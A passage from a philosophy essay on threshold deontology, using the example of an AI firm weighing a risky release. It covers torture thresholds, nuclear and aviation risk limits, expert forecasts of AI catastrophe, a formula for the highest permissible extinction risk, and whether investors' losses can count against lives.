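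Such a rule still has awkward cases. A nurse who goes in to treat the hostages has volunteered for the danger too, but she didn't go in to change the total, so it would be harsh not to count her. An officer who knew nothing of the trick might arrive to find 100 people about to die. If she can get the man in the wheelchair out, she should, which brings the number back to 99. If she can't, it is hard to tell her that his life doesn't count because her colleagues deceived him. But if it does count for her, the police can get what they want by handing the case to someone who doesn't know what they did.

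### The brother and the sister

In Alexander's remaining case, there are again 100 hostages, and the police are holding the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. They aren't sure that torturing one sibling will be enough, so they torture both, and the terrorist tells them where the hostages are. Under the threshold in this case, saving 100 lives justifies torturing one person but not two. Alexander asks whether the police violated the rights of both siblings or only one, and if only one, whose. If they violated only one sibling's rights, then half of the suffering they caused was permissible, as though the siblings were a resource and the police had used too much of it.

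According to Cook, if the police had to torture both siblings to save anyone, both tortures were wrong. If torturing one would have been enough, the police broke the constraint once without justification, which Cook calls an impersonal wrong. Both siblings suffered, but the unjustified breach didn't wrong either of them in particular, so we don't need to say whose right the police violated.

This gives up too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among deontology's advantages that it can explain why particular people have standing to complain when others breach duties owed to them. If the unjustified torture wronged neither sibling in particular, it is unclear why either has more right to complain than anyone else.

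A simpler answer is that the police violated the rights of both siblings. The threshold at most allowed them to torture one and spare the other, but they tortured both. A coin toss would have given each sibling an even chance of being spared. The police denied both of them that chance, so neither torture was permissible.

The police's uncertainty also removes much of the puzzle. If there are exactly 100 hostages and we multiply uncertain benefits by their probability, torturing one sibling with a 90 percent chance of success saves 90 people on average, which is below the threshold. The police may therefore torture one sibling only if they are certain it will work, and then they have no reason to torture the other.

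### More than enough lives at stake

Suppose there are 1,000 hostages, which is well past the threshold for torturing one person. If only consequences count past the threshold, and a death is at least as bad as a torture, the police may torture 400 of the terrorist's relatives to save the hostages. If they must instead save at least 100 people for each person they torture, they may torture at most ten.

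The ratio fits better with Moore's reply to Alexander in Hurd's collection, that the more stringent obligation prevails. An emergency that outweighs one person's right not to be tortured doesn't cancel anyone else's. The next victim has an equally strong right, so the police need enough additional lives at stake to outweigh that right too.

However, the police have to apply the ratio to each additional torture, not only to the total. Suppose torturing the brother would free 900 hostages, and torturing the sister as well would free another 50. Together the two tortures would save 950 people, far more than the 200 that the ratio requires. But torturing the sister would save only 50 of them, so the police should spare her. If neither torture would achieve anything without the other, the police have to judge the two together.

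The same question arises for an AI firm with a very strong case for release. Suppose *k* is 50 and the drugs would save two hundred thousand people, but release would also cause a thousand expected deaths. Another month of safety work would halve the risk, but five thousand people would die because of the delay. Releasing now would mean fewer deaths overall, because the delay would prevent only five hundred expected deaths. A firm that applied the threshold only to the totals would also go ahead, since 200 to 1 is well above it. But releasing now instead of in a month saves only ten people for each additional expected death, so at a *k* of 50 the firm has to wait.

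### Is this consequentialism after all?

Giving extra weight to harm one causes personally raises the suspicion that threshold deontology is just an unusual form of consequentialism. Amartya Sen had described, though not recommended, a theory in which the same results can have different values for different people. In *Against Evaluator Relativity*, Regan (1983) gives the example of a theory under which Jones should care more about his own child's welfare than about the welfare of Smith's child, and Smith should care more about his own child's. Each then tries to bring about the results he ranks best.

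Such a theory can reproduce a sliding threshold. Suppose each person must count a death she causes as *k* times as bad as any other death. Killing *n* people then counts as *k* × *n* deaths, and standing by while *m* people die counts as *m*. Killing is at least as good as standing by exactly when *m* is at least *k* × *n*, which is the condition a sliding threshold sets. The extra weight applies only to a person's own killings, so if *k* is 50, she may not commit one murder to stop other people from committing two.

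The match isn't quite complete. Deontologists also forbid a person to kill one person now to avoid killing two later, so the extra weight has to apply only to what a person does now. And a consequentialist who must produce the best results has to kill once *m* exceeds *k* × *n*, whereas some threshold deontologists hold that killing is then permissible but not required. A consequentialist could adjust the theory further to copy these verdicts, but it would look less and less like an independent account of which results are good.

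Regan argues that such a theory doesn't explain its own verdicts. Traditional consequentialists think that an act is right *because* its results are good. Sen had compared moral points of view to views of Mount Everest, which might be beautiful from the south but not from the east. Regan replies that the views differ because different patterns of light reach the two viewers, and nothing similar explains why a boy's broken leg should be worse from his father's position than from a neighbor's. Even if it is worse, the theory still has to explain why the father should act on his own ranking rather than the neighbor's. If the only answer is that the theory requires it, the goodness of the results no longer explains why his act is right.

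Likewise, the consequentialist gives a killing a weight of 50 only because we already think it wrong to kill one person to save 49. If the healthy patient in Transplant asked why the surgeon shouldn't operate, he would expect an answer about himself, not about how the results rank from the surgeon's position.

Regan adds that people with different rankings may have to give each other bad advice. In a hospital porter's ranking, the surgeon's killing of the healthy patient is one ordinary death, so five deaths are worse. Unless the porter's advice counts as a wrong of its own, the porter ought to urge the surgeon to operate, even though the theory forbids the surgeon to do so. A threshold deontologist can say that the patient's right gives the porter a reason not to encourage the killing. Some deontologists can't give that reply, because they think constraints are about avoiding wrongdoing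 oneself and needn't give anyone else a reason to support them.

A deontological reason for the threshold itself would also help. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, bases one on respect for persons. Respect forbids treating people in certain ways, but it also requires taking account of everyone a choice affects. Johnson argues that someone who would let any number of people die rather than kill one isn't really taking account of them, since their fate could never change the decision. On this view, as on Cook's, the constraint still matters past the threshold.

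An absolutist could answer that other people's fate does change her decisions whenever she can save them without breaking a constraint. Johnson has to claim that their fate must sometimes change her decisions even when saving them would break a constraint, which the absolutist denies. But Johnson can answer the charge that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism without convincing absolutists. A person who accepts a threshold out of respect for everyone involved isn't a consequentialist, even if a consequentialist with the right weights would always make the same choices.

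## How much would have to be at stake to outweigh a risk of AI catastrophe?

The disaster risked by the firm's release would kill a million people, but some AI researchers fear systems that could kill everyone. Two numbers matter in either case. One is the level of tolerable risk, below which imposing a risk needs no special justification. The other is how much good would override the constraint against imposing risks above that level.

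### What other industries tolerate

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to put numbers on tolerable risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects many of them. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

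Between the two nuclear limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics find this rule vague and think it discourages innovation. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Regulators wrote this seemingly absolute limit for ordinary power stations, and they had no reason to ask what they would allow if a power station could save a city.

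These limits protect individuals. Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and those limits vary enormously. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, and any probability above one in ten thousand per year is unacceptable. Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations are a hundred thousand times stricter.

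The firm's release shows why the second kind of limit is necessary. British nuclear regulators would call each person's one-in-eight-million risk broadly acceptable. But the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, while the British transport limits allow at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand.

If a system could kill everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the disaster. Applying the nuclear limits would then mean accepting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year and rejecting anything above one in ten thousand. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree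 about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

Extending the accident limits gives a much lower figure. A one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of 1,000 deaths averages a tenth of a death per year. An accident that would kill eight billion people stays within that average only if its probability is at most one in eighty billion per year. So the highest acceptable annual risk of extinction could be one in ten thousand or one in eighty billion, depending on which British rule we extend.

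Neither number has a deep justification. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept in activities like driving, and only a few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. These limits are therefore no less arbitrary than Nagel's fifty deaths, but they work as public rules because everyone knows them before anyone builds the plant.

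### Risk limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues made an early case for limits of this kind in AI. Companies had already begun to adopt capability thresholds, which trigger extra safety measures when a model can, for example, help someone acquire a biological weapon. But they hadn't said how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. A company that sets its limit before estimating the risk can't see the estimate and then decide that it was acceptable all along.

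The paper acknowledges that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a company subject to a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. It therefore recommends using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on those thresholds. It proposes no specific number, but suggests that a limit could be higher when the expected benefits are greater. That is reasonable for a regulator, but it mixes tolerable risk, which is small enough to need no justification, with the override, where a product's benefits may justify the risk.

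At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) offered guidance on setting them in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They count large-scale discrimination and economic disruption among the possible intolerable risks, along with weapons and loss of control. They recommend thresholds for some outcomes, with "good, not perfect" as the standard, but give no definitive likelihoods. Their most useful advice for the firm is to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. If the engineers' estimate of one in a thousand could be too low by a factor of ten, the firm should plan for one in a hundred.

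Methods for assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe are still missing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that the Seoul commitments, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules all call for risk assessment but largely leave open how to do it. Nuclear engineers have had a method since the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works if engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system that people use in all kinds of settings.

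According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Few people would dispute that. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of dying from it would be about 2 percent a year, two hundred times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

A firm that adopted the nuclear limits today couldn't show that its most capable system met them. Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate before release that the risk is small. That seems right, because otherwise a firm could keep its risk officially tolerable by not investigating it. Until a firm can demonstrate this, it should assume that it needs an override.

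### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that this was only the risk he would tolerate, not a forecast, as some readers had assumed. He separately put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction at about 2 percent, and the chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity at about the same or higher. The difference between a tolerance and a forecast matters because someone who tolerates a 2 percent risk but comes to believe the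 risk is 10 percent should want to stop.

Häggström presents the 2 percent as a limit on AI development in general, justified by the hope that AI will save us from other dangers. Aaronson did express that hope, but he defined the figure in terms of knowledge, which is a weak reason to override a constraint against killing. A 2 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average. Moore cared most about averting something horrible, which learning the answers would not do, and Brennan wouldn't count satisfied curiosity toward justifying a killing at all.

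Accepting a risk is also different from imposing one. A scientist may be so curious about quantum gravity that she would take a 2 percent chance of dying to understand it, but that doesn't entitle her to impose the same chance on people who have never wondered about it. A threshold deontologist needs to know which gambles a person may make with other people's lives, and the Faust parameter measures only which gamble she would take.

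Häggström's main objection is that people would apply the 2 percent to each new model separately, so the risks would add up. He doesn't give an exact Faust parameter of his own, but he says it is far above 10⁻³⁰, a probability too small to worry about, and far below the current danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

### The Trinity test

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for risking everyone's life. Before the first nuclear explosion, its physicists considered whether the bomb might set off a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that they thought this very unlikely, but three of them looked into it more closely because so much was at stake. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. We now know the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that for certain.

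The three physicists ended a report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström quotes this sentence and writes that the project went ahead despite the uncertainty. But he dates the report to 1946, the year after the test, so the sentence isn't evidence of what officials had read when they approved the test. It does suggest that the physicists still weren't fully satisfied with their argument a year later.

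He compares this with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed. The comparison is fair in that both statements were cautiously worded. However, the physicists could try to answer a well-defined question with known physics, while AI developers have no similar calculation to check. The fact that a wartime government once took such a risk and nothing went wrong also doesn't show that taking it was permissible.

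### How dangerous do experts think AI is?

Some of the most alarming estimates come from people inside the industry. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI systems from human feedback, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He said at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control "to an acceptable level" (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that it was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). In a podcast interview the same month, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

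Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he doesn't equate a takeover with everyone dying. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science as estimating a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

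Forecasts from larger groups are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts forecast the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their answers depended heavily on whether AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant, or progressed rapidly and matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

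| Forecaster | Outcome | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | about 50% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | AI kills everyone within a decade | more than 10% |
| Median expert | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
| Median expert | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |

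Shendruk objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Nobody can estimate the risk by counting past AI catastrophes, and the spread of the estimates shows how much they depend on personal judgment. But a lack of data is no reason to think that the risk is tolerable. Even the lowest figure in the table, a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 of losing at least a tenth of humanity, implies a risk to each person of roughly one in fifty thousand a year if the victims could be anyone. That is between the two British nuclear limits, so a nuclear operator would have to keep reducing it. If AI progress is rapid, the risk is about twelve times higher and exceeds the upper limit.

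The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed former officials, retired officers and other national security specialists. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths by 2050. Sixty-one percent put the probability of a catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI.

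These estimates are for AI as a whole, and any single release accounts for only part of the danger. A firm might therefore argue that its system adds very little to the risk its rivals already create. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every firm reasons this way, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator has to decide which risks to count as the baseline before any firm can claim that its contribution is tolerable.

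### A limit for a release that could kill everyone

If the risk isn't tolerable, the firm has to show that enough is at stake to outweigh it. The threshold ratio *k* lets us calculate how much is enough. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published standard.

Suppose a release has a probability *p* of killing all *N* people alive. If that doesn't happen, it saves a fraction *s* of them from death. On average, the release kills *p* × *N* people and saves (1 − *p*) × *s* × *N*. It meets the threshold only if the number saved is at least *k* times the number killed. *N* appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

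(1 − *p*) × *s* ≥ *k* × *p*,

or, solving for *p*,

*p* ≤ *s* / (*k* + *s*).

The highest permissible probability of killing everyone is then as follows:

| Share of people saved if all goes well | *k* = 1 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (*s* = 1) | 50% | about 2% | about 1% | 0.1% |
| One in ten (*s* = 0.1) | 9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in a hundred (*s* = 0.01) | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

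The top row assumes the largest benefit possible, since no release could save more people than there are. A threshold deontologist with a *k* of 50 could therefore never accept more than about a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. This is almost exactly Aaronson's Faust parameter, but his reward was only having humanity's questions answered, while the reward here is saving every living person from death, which would take something like a large extension of human life.

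Realistic benefits are much smaller. About 60 million people die each year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. At a *k* of 50, preventing all of those deaths for a year would justify at most about a one-in-seven-thousand chance of killing everyone. If the firm's system threatened all of humanity and its drugs saved twenty thousand people, the limit would be one in twenty million.

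The formula also gives the highest *k* that someone who accepts a given risk can hold. If success would save everyone, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is permissible only if *k* is 9 or lower. That is a weak constraint, not far above the five lives that fail to justify killing the patient in Transplant. Someone who thinks that side effects are easier to justify than using people might choose a *k* of 10, but that still allows only a 9 percent risk. Accepting a 50 percent risk would require a *k* of 1, which is no constraint.

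The highest *k* that fits the majority's answers in Ryazanov and colleagues' missile study is 1.25, which would permit a gamble with a 44 percent chance of killing everyone and a 56 percent chance of saving everyone. It is hard to believe that the participants would have endorsed this gamble, so their answers probably don't reveal a ratio they would apply to all of humanity.

### What the limit takes for granted

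The derivation assumes that the ratio stays the same however many people are at risk. Wonnell's atomic bomb case raised doubts about that. If the required ratio falls when most of humanity is at stake, the limit on *p* becomes more lenient. But his bomb was the only way to prevent otherwise certain extinction. Most AI releases aren't needed to prevent certain extinction, so the example gives a company little reason to claim a lower ratio.

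The second assumption is that harms should be multiplied by their probability. If the constraint instead applies in full to any risk above a cut-off, the firm would have to save *k* times as many people as exist. That is impossible for any *k* above 1, so no benefit could justify the risk. If *k* instead rises with *p*, as Lazar's view implies, a single 2 percent risk might be impermissible even where two separate 1 percent risks would be permissible.

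The benefits are uncertain too. A firm that thinks its system has a one-in-four chance of saving a tenth of humanity should use an *s* of 0.025, not 0.1. Someone who shares Nagel's demand for extreme certainty would hardly count such a benefit.

Perhaps the most important objection is that the people put at risk also stand to benefit. The healthy patient in Transplant gains nothing from the operation, but everyone whom this release might kill also has a chance of being saved by it. A patient who will soon die without surgery can reasonably choose an operation that kills one patient in three, and her surgeon doesn't need to save fifty people for each one who dies. According to this objection, a firm doesn't need to either, if its release is a good gamble for every person it endangers.

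The required ratio, *k*, would need to exceed 1 because the gamble isn't equally good for everyone and most people haven't agreed to it. A dying man might welcome a 10 percent risk that a healthy child's parents would refuse on her behalf. The formula counts all deaths equally, even though the child could lose seventy years and the man only a few weeks. A *k* of 1 might be enough if everyone who faced the risk had freely accepted it. Otherwise, a higher ratio protects those who would refuse.

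### Counting future generations

The calculation so far includes only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and many philosophers, following Derek Parfit, think this loss makes extinction much worse than the deaths alone. A simple way to include it is to treat extinction as *w* times as bad as those deaths, which changes the limit to *s* / (*k* × *w* + *s*). If *w* is 10 and *k* is 50, a release that would otherwise save everyone may carry a risk of no more than 0.2 percent.

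Counting each future person makes the limit far stricter. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet, more than a million for each person alive today. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means losing ten billion lives on average instead of 8,000.

It is debatable whether *k* should apply to these lives. Someone who is never born has no right to life that the firm could infringe, so their loss may count only as a bad consequence, with no extra weight. But so many future lives are at stake that the answer hardly matters. Even if the release would otherwise save everyone alive, the limit on the risk is about one in 1.25 million, whether *k* is 1 or 1,000. The constraint against killing then makes almost no difference, and a threshold deontologist and a consequentialist would reject nearly the same releases.

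Future generations can also count in favor of releasing an AI system, if it would protect humanity from other causes of extinction. Suppose a system adds a 2 percent chance of extinction but removes a 4 percent chance from other causes. A consequentialist would approve the release, and so would a threshold deontologist who gives the unborn no extra protection, because the future lives it saves on average outweigh the expected losses. But if *k* applies to the whole catastrophe and equals 50, the system would have to remove fifty times as much risk as it adds. Adding a 2 percent risk would then be justified only if extinction were otherwise certain and the system removed that entire risk.

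Häggström thinks longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, has a lot going for it, but he has come to see it as an impractical detour in arguments about AI. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates include people living in other galaxies or as computer simulations, and on those figures even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström suspects that crossing a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who accepts such estimates has to treat some level of risk as tolerable to carry on with everyday activities. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone fails at a *k* of 50 even counting only the eight billion people alive today, so the stricter limits aren't needed to condemn it.

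## Can investors' losses or lost profits count towards the threshold?

So far, the benefits weighed against the danger have been lives saved, but a real board would also hear a lot about money. If it cancels the release, the share price falls, employees lose their jobs, and a rival may take the customers. On Moore's view, as Alexander summarizes it, averting something horrible does more to justify breaking a constraint than making people quite well off does. This gives some reason to doubt that these commercial stakes carry much weight. Extra profit makes people well off, but it is less clear whether a financial loss could be bad enough to count as horrible.

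### Losses and missed gains

Suppose canceling the release cuts the firm's share price from $80 to $40. An early employee who got her shares for $1 each is still rich and has only missed a gain. A retired teacher who bought at $80 has lost half his investment. His loss is real, but part of what he paid for was the market's expectation that the release would go ahead. If the firm was never entitled to endanger the public, he is like someone who bought a stolen painting in good faith and loses money when the owner takes it back, but isn't wronged by the owner.

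Some deontologists don't distinguish losses from missed gains. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson deliberately uses "bad for a person" to include missing out on something good, much as economists count opportunity costs. In that sense, the fortune the employee misses out on counts, and so do the teacher's lost savings. But Thomson also thinks it matters how the gains and losses are spread among people, which is a bigger problem for the firm.

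### Adding up small losses

Thomson thinks I may kick a man in the shin, causing him brief pain, if this saves four lives. She doubts that I may kick him to give a huge number of people a tiny satisfaction each, even if their satisfactions add up to a great deal. She therefore suggests that "where claims are concerned, the numbers do not count", meaning that infringing someone's right is permissible only if at least one other person's gain would be enough to justify it on its own.

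On this rule, investors' losses could never justify killing anyone, because no single investor's loss could. But the rule also forbids killing one person to save billions, since saving one life isn't enough to justify taking another. Thomson accepts this. She suspects that people who find it hard to accept are thinking that the victim ought to volunteer, and she replies that even when people ought to donate blood, we may not take it by force. A threshold deontologist has to reject her rule, and none of Thomson's further arguments depend on it. She adds that anyone who rejects it still needs some limit on adding up gains, since nobody may kill a person to spare billions a minor headache.

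T. M. Scanlon's best-known example has the same structure. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room with a mashed hand, and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. He argues that we should compare people's objections one at a time, and that no viewer's objection to missing part of a match is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to more shocks. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the case and doubts that Scanlon's verdict matches most people's convictions, though he seems to be at least half joking.

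Comparing objections only one at a time makes it hard to explain why we should rescue five strangers from one rock rather than one stranger from another. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says his earlier treatment of this problem was mistaken. He thinks that a principle allowing us to save the one fails to take everyone's reasons into account, so it conflicts with his own basic idea that moral principles must be justifiable to everyone. His argument concerns people who all face the same loss, so it does not support the claim that enough disappointed viewers could outweigh Jones.

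Threshold deontologists need a rule that adds up deaths but leaves out headaches. Frances Kamm has proposed one, which Voorhoeve explains and extends in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*. Anyone who is otherwise healthy has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save a stranger's life. Since each person has this duty, no number of sore throats can outweigh a life. But nobody has a duty to give up an arm for a stranger, so Voorhoeve concludes that the loss of enough arms can outweigh a life. He would let us add up a smaller loss against a death only if a person could permissibly spare herself that loss instead of saving the stranger. Voorhoeve (2014) calls this principle "Aggregate Relevant Claims" in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. He thinks Kamm's own view is sometimes too strict. She has also written that curing even 10,000 people of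 paraplegia couldn't take priority over saving one life, and he finds it absurd that a public health service should decide that way.

Under Voorhoeve's test, whether investors' losses count depends on how much each investor would lose. A saver with $200,000 in a pension fund that holds 3 percent of its assets in the firm would lose $6,000 if the firm became worthless. Many people would say she ought to give up $6,000 to save a stranger's life. If so, losses like hers don't count, however many savers there are. But hardly anyone thinks she has to give up the whole $200,000. If a crash would leave people destitute in old age, their losses pass the test, and enough of them could outweigh a death.

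However, the test is about whom to rescue, whereas the firm is deciding whether to put people in danger. I may let a stranger die rather than lose my arm, but I may not kill a stranger to keep it. So when a firm would endanger people, we should count only losses serious enough that a person might be allowed to put a bystander in comparable danger to avoid them. Losing food, shelter or medical care might qualify, but it is hard to see how losing a good return on an investment could.

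Money may not even count as a tie-breaker. In *How to count sore throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) discuss a choice between saving one person's life and saving another person's life while also curing a sore throat. They defend the view that we should toss a coin, because it is disrespectful to deny somebody a fair 50 percent chance of living over a sore throat. By the same reasoning, if a firm had to run a dangerous trial in one of two cities, and the danger was equal in both, it shouldn't choose a city because the trial would earn slightly more there.

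### A loophole for thinly spread risks

The firm could try to use these limits to its advantage. Its release gives each person on Earth a one-in-eight-million chance of dying in the disaster. If a life is worth $10 million, that risk amounts to about $1.25 per person. An investor who would lose $6,000 has much more at stake than anyone else in the world, so the investor has the stronger claim when people are compared one by one. Some philosophers treat small risks this way. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, Michael Otsuka appeals to Kamm's idea to explain why many people's complaints about a low risk of death shouldn't add up against the certainty of serious harm to one person.

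But if the disaster happens, a million people will die, and each of them will lose far more than $1.25. As in McCarthy's river case, spreading the danger doesn't remove their complaints. It makes more sense to start with what each victim would lose, which is their life, and then discount for the chance that the disaster won't happen. The loophole disappears if the disaster would kill everyone, because each person would then face a 10 percent chance of dying, and nobody would call that a trivial complaint.

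### Do speed limits trade lives for convenience?

There is a serious case for adding up small losses after all. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives. The main drawback would be longer journeys, yet few people think we are obliged to have such a limit. We apparently believe that enough small inconveniences can outweigh some deaths. If so, it is hard to see why enough small financial losses couldn't.

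A more abstract argument supports the same conclusion. One death seems less bad than some large number of people losing both legs. Each of those injuries seems less bad than some number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. If each outcome is worse than the one before, then some number of headaches is worse than a death. Each step is difficult to reject. But a threshold deontologist can accept the conclusion as a claim about which outcome is worse and still deny that it determines what we may do to people. For example, five deaths are worse than one, but the surgeon in Transplant still may not kill one patient to save five.

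Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many of the proposed alternatives to aggregation are aggregation under another name. The others, she argues, work only for the unusual cases that philosophers tend to discuss, and would bring social life to a halt if applied to ordinary risky activities.

Scanlon's recent paper suggests a reply. He holds that people's reasons for rejecting a principle include the general effects of living under it, not only what happens on one occasion. A very low speed limit would lengthen commutes, deliveries and visits to relatives for the rest of our lives. Most people who bear the risks of traffic also benefit from faster roads, so each of them could reasonably prefer those roads for her own sake. This is Hansson's fair system of risk-taking again. By contrast, a farmer who owns no shares bears the same risk from the release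 as the investors do but gets none of the dividends.

Fried's point still counts against the most extreme alternative, that money never matters where lives are concerned. Wonnell notes that Zamir and Medina give lives lexical priority over money, which means that no sum can outweigh a life. This would be ruinous as a rule for public spending, because a government would have to keep paying for tiny safety improvements until it had nothing left for schools or parks. It is much more plausible as a rule about which benefits can justify putting people in serious danger.

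In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, Spector argues that judges who weigh rights against other interests case by case end up relying on intuition, which leaves room for arbitrary decisions. He would prefer them to follow priority rules that people have settled in advance by moral deliberation. For dangerous technologies, a legislature could adopt a priority rule that commercial losses never count towards overriding the constraint. The public would then not need to trust a firm's estimates of those losses.

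### Pensions, jobs and a financial crash

The strongest commercial argument for release is about the harm the firm's failure would do to the public, rather than lost dividends. Suppose the firm is so large that its failure would set off a financial crisis. Pension funds around the world hold its shares, banks have lent to its suppliers, and hundreds of thousands of jobs depend on the data centers it has ordered. Some people would die because of the crisis, and a threshold deontologist plainly has to count their deaths.

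There is evidence that losing a job can kill. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rates in the following year were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life if the later increase in death rates lasted. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler estimated in 2014 that the Great Recession was associated with at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America.

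Total deaths don't necessarily rise in a recession, though. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), Christopher Ruhm found that when unemployment in an American state rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about half a percent. Suicides went up, but deaths from most other major causes, including traffic accidents, went down. Both findings can be true, since the people who lose their jobs are a small part of the population. A firm that wanted to count deaths from a crash would have to show that the crash would cause more deaths than it prevented.

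Suppose canceling the release would cause a crash that killed 10,000 people. At a *k* of 50, the firm needs to save 50,000 people. The drugs would save 20,000 and avoiding the crash would save 10,000, which leaves the firm 20,000 short. If the system could kill everyone, saving 10,000 lives would justify a risk of no more than one in 40 million.

Deaths caused by a financial loss count in full, but the size of the loss adds nothing to them. If people lost a trillion dollars they could easily afford to lose, and nobody went hungry, there would be nothing to weigh against a death. A much smaller loss could be a disaster for people with no other savings.

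The firm also has to show that endangering the public is the only way to prevent the harm. Thomson holds that even a large benefit doesn't justify infringing a weak right if there is a way to get the same benefit without infringing anyone's right. Governments can insure bank deposits, guarantee pensions and support people who are out of work. These measures are expensive, and governments may refuse to take them or act too late, but when they are available, they can protect pensioners from ruin without the release. If the firm's failure would be catastrophic only because the firm borrowed recklessly, it helped create the emergency, like the police who lured the man in the wheelchair towards the bomb.

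### What investors can ask of managers

Investors also accepted the risk that their shares would lose value, including the risk that a product would prove too dangerous to sell. They can lose only what they put in, and in return they get a share of any profits. The people whom the release endangers made no such bargain, and they could lose everything. This weakens the investors' complaint, but less so for people like a nurse whose employer puts her pension into an index fund, who may not know that she owns part of an AI company.

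Managers sometimes reply that they have a special duty to shareholders, whose money they look after, but even the most famous defense of that duty gives them little support. The economist Milton Friedman held that managers should serve the owners' interests but must also keep contracts, obey the law and meet ordinary moral expectations. The Cato Institute's *Business Ethics Gone Wrong*, which defends his position, describes obligations to people other than shareholders as side constraints on the pursuit of shareholders' interests.

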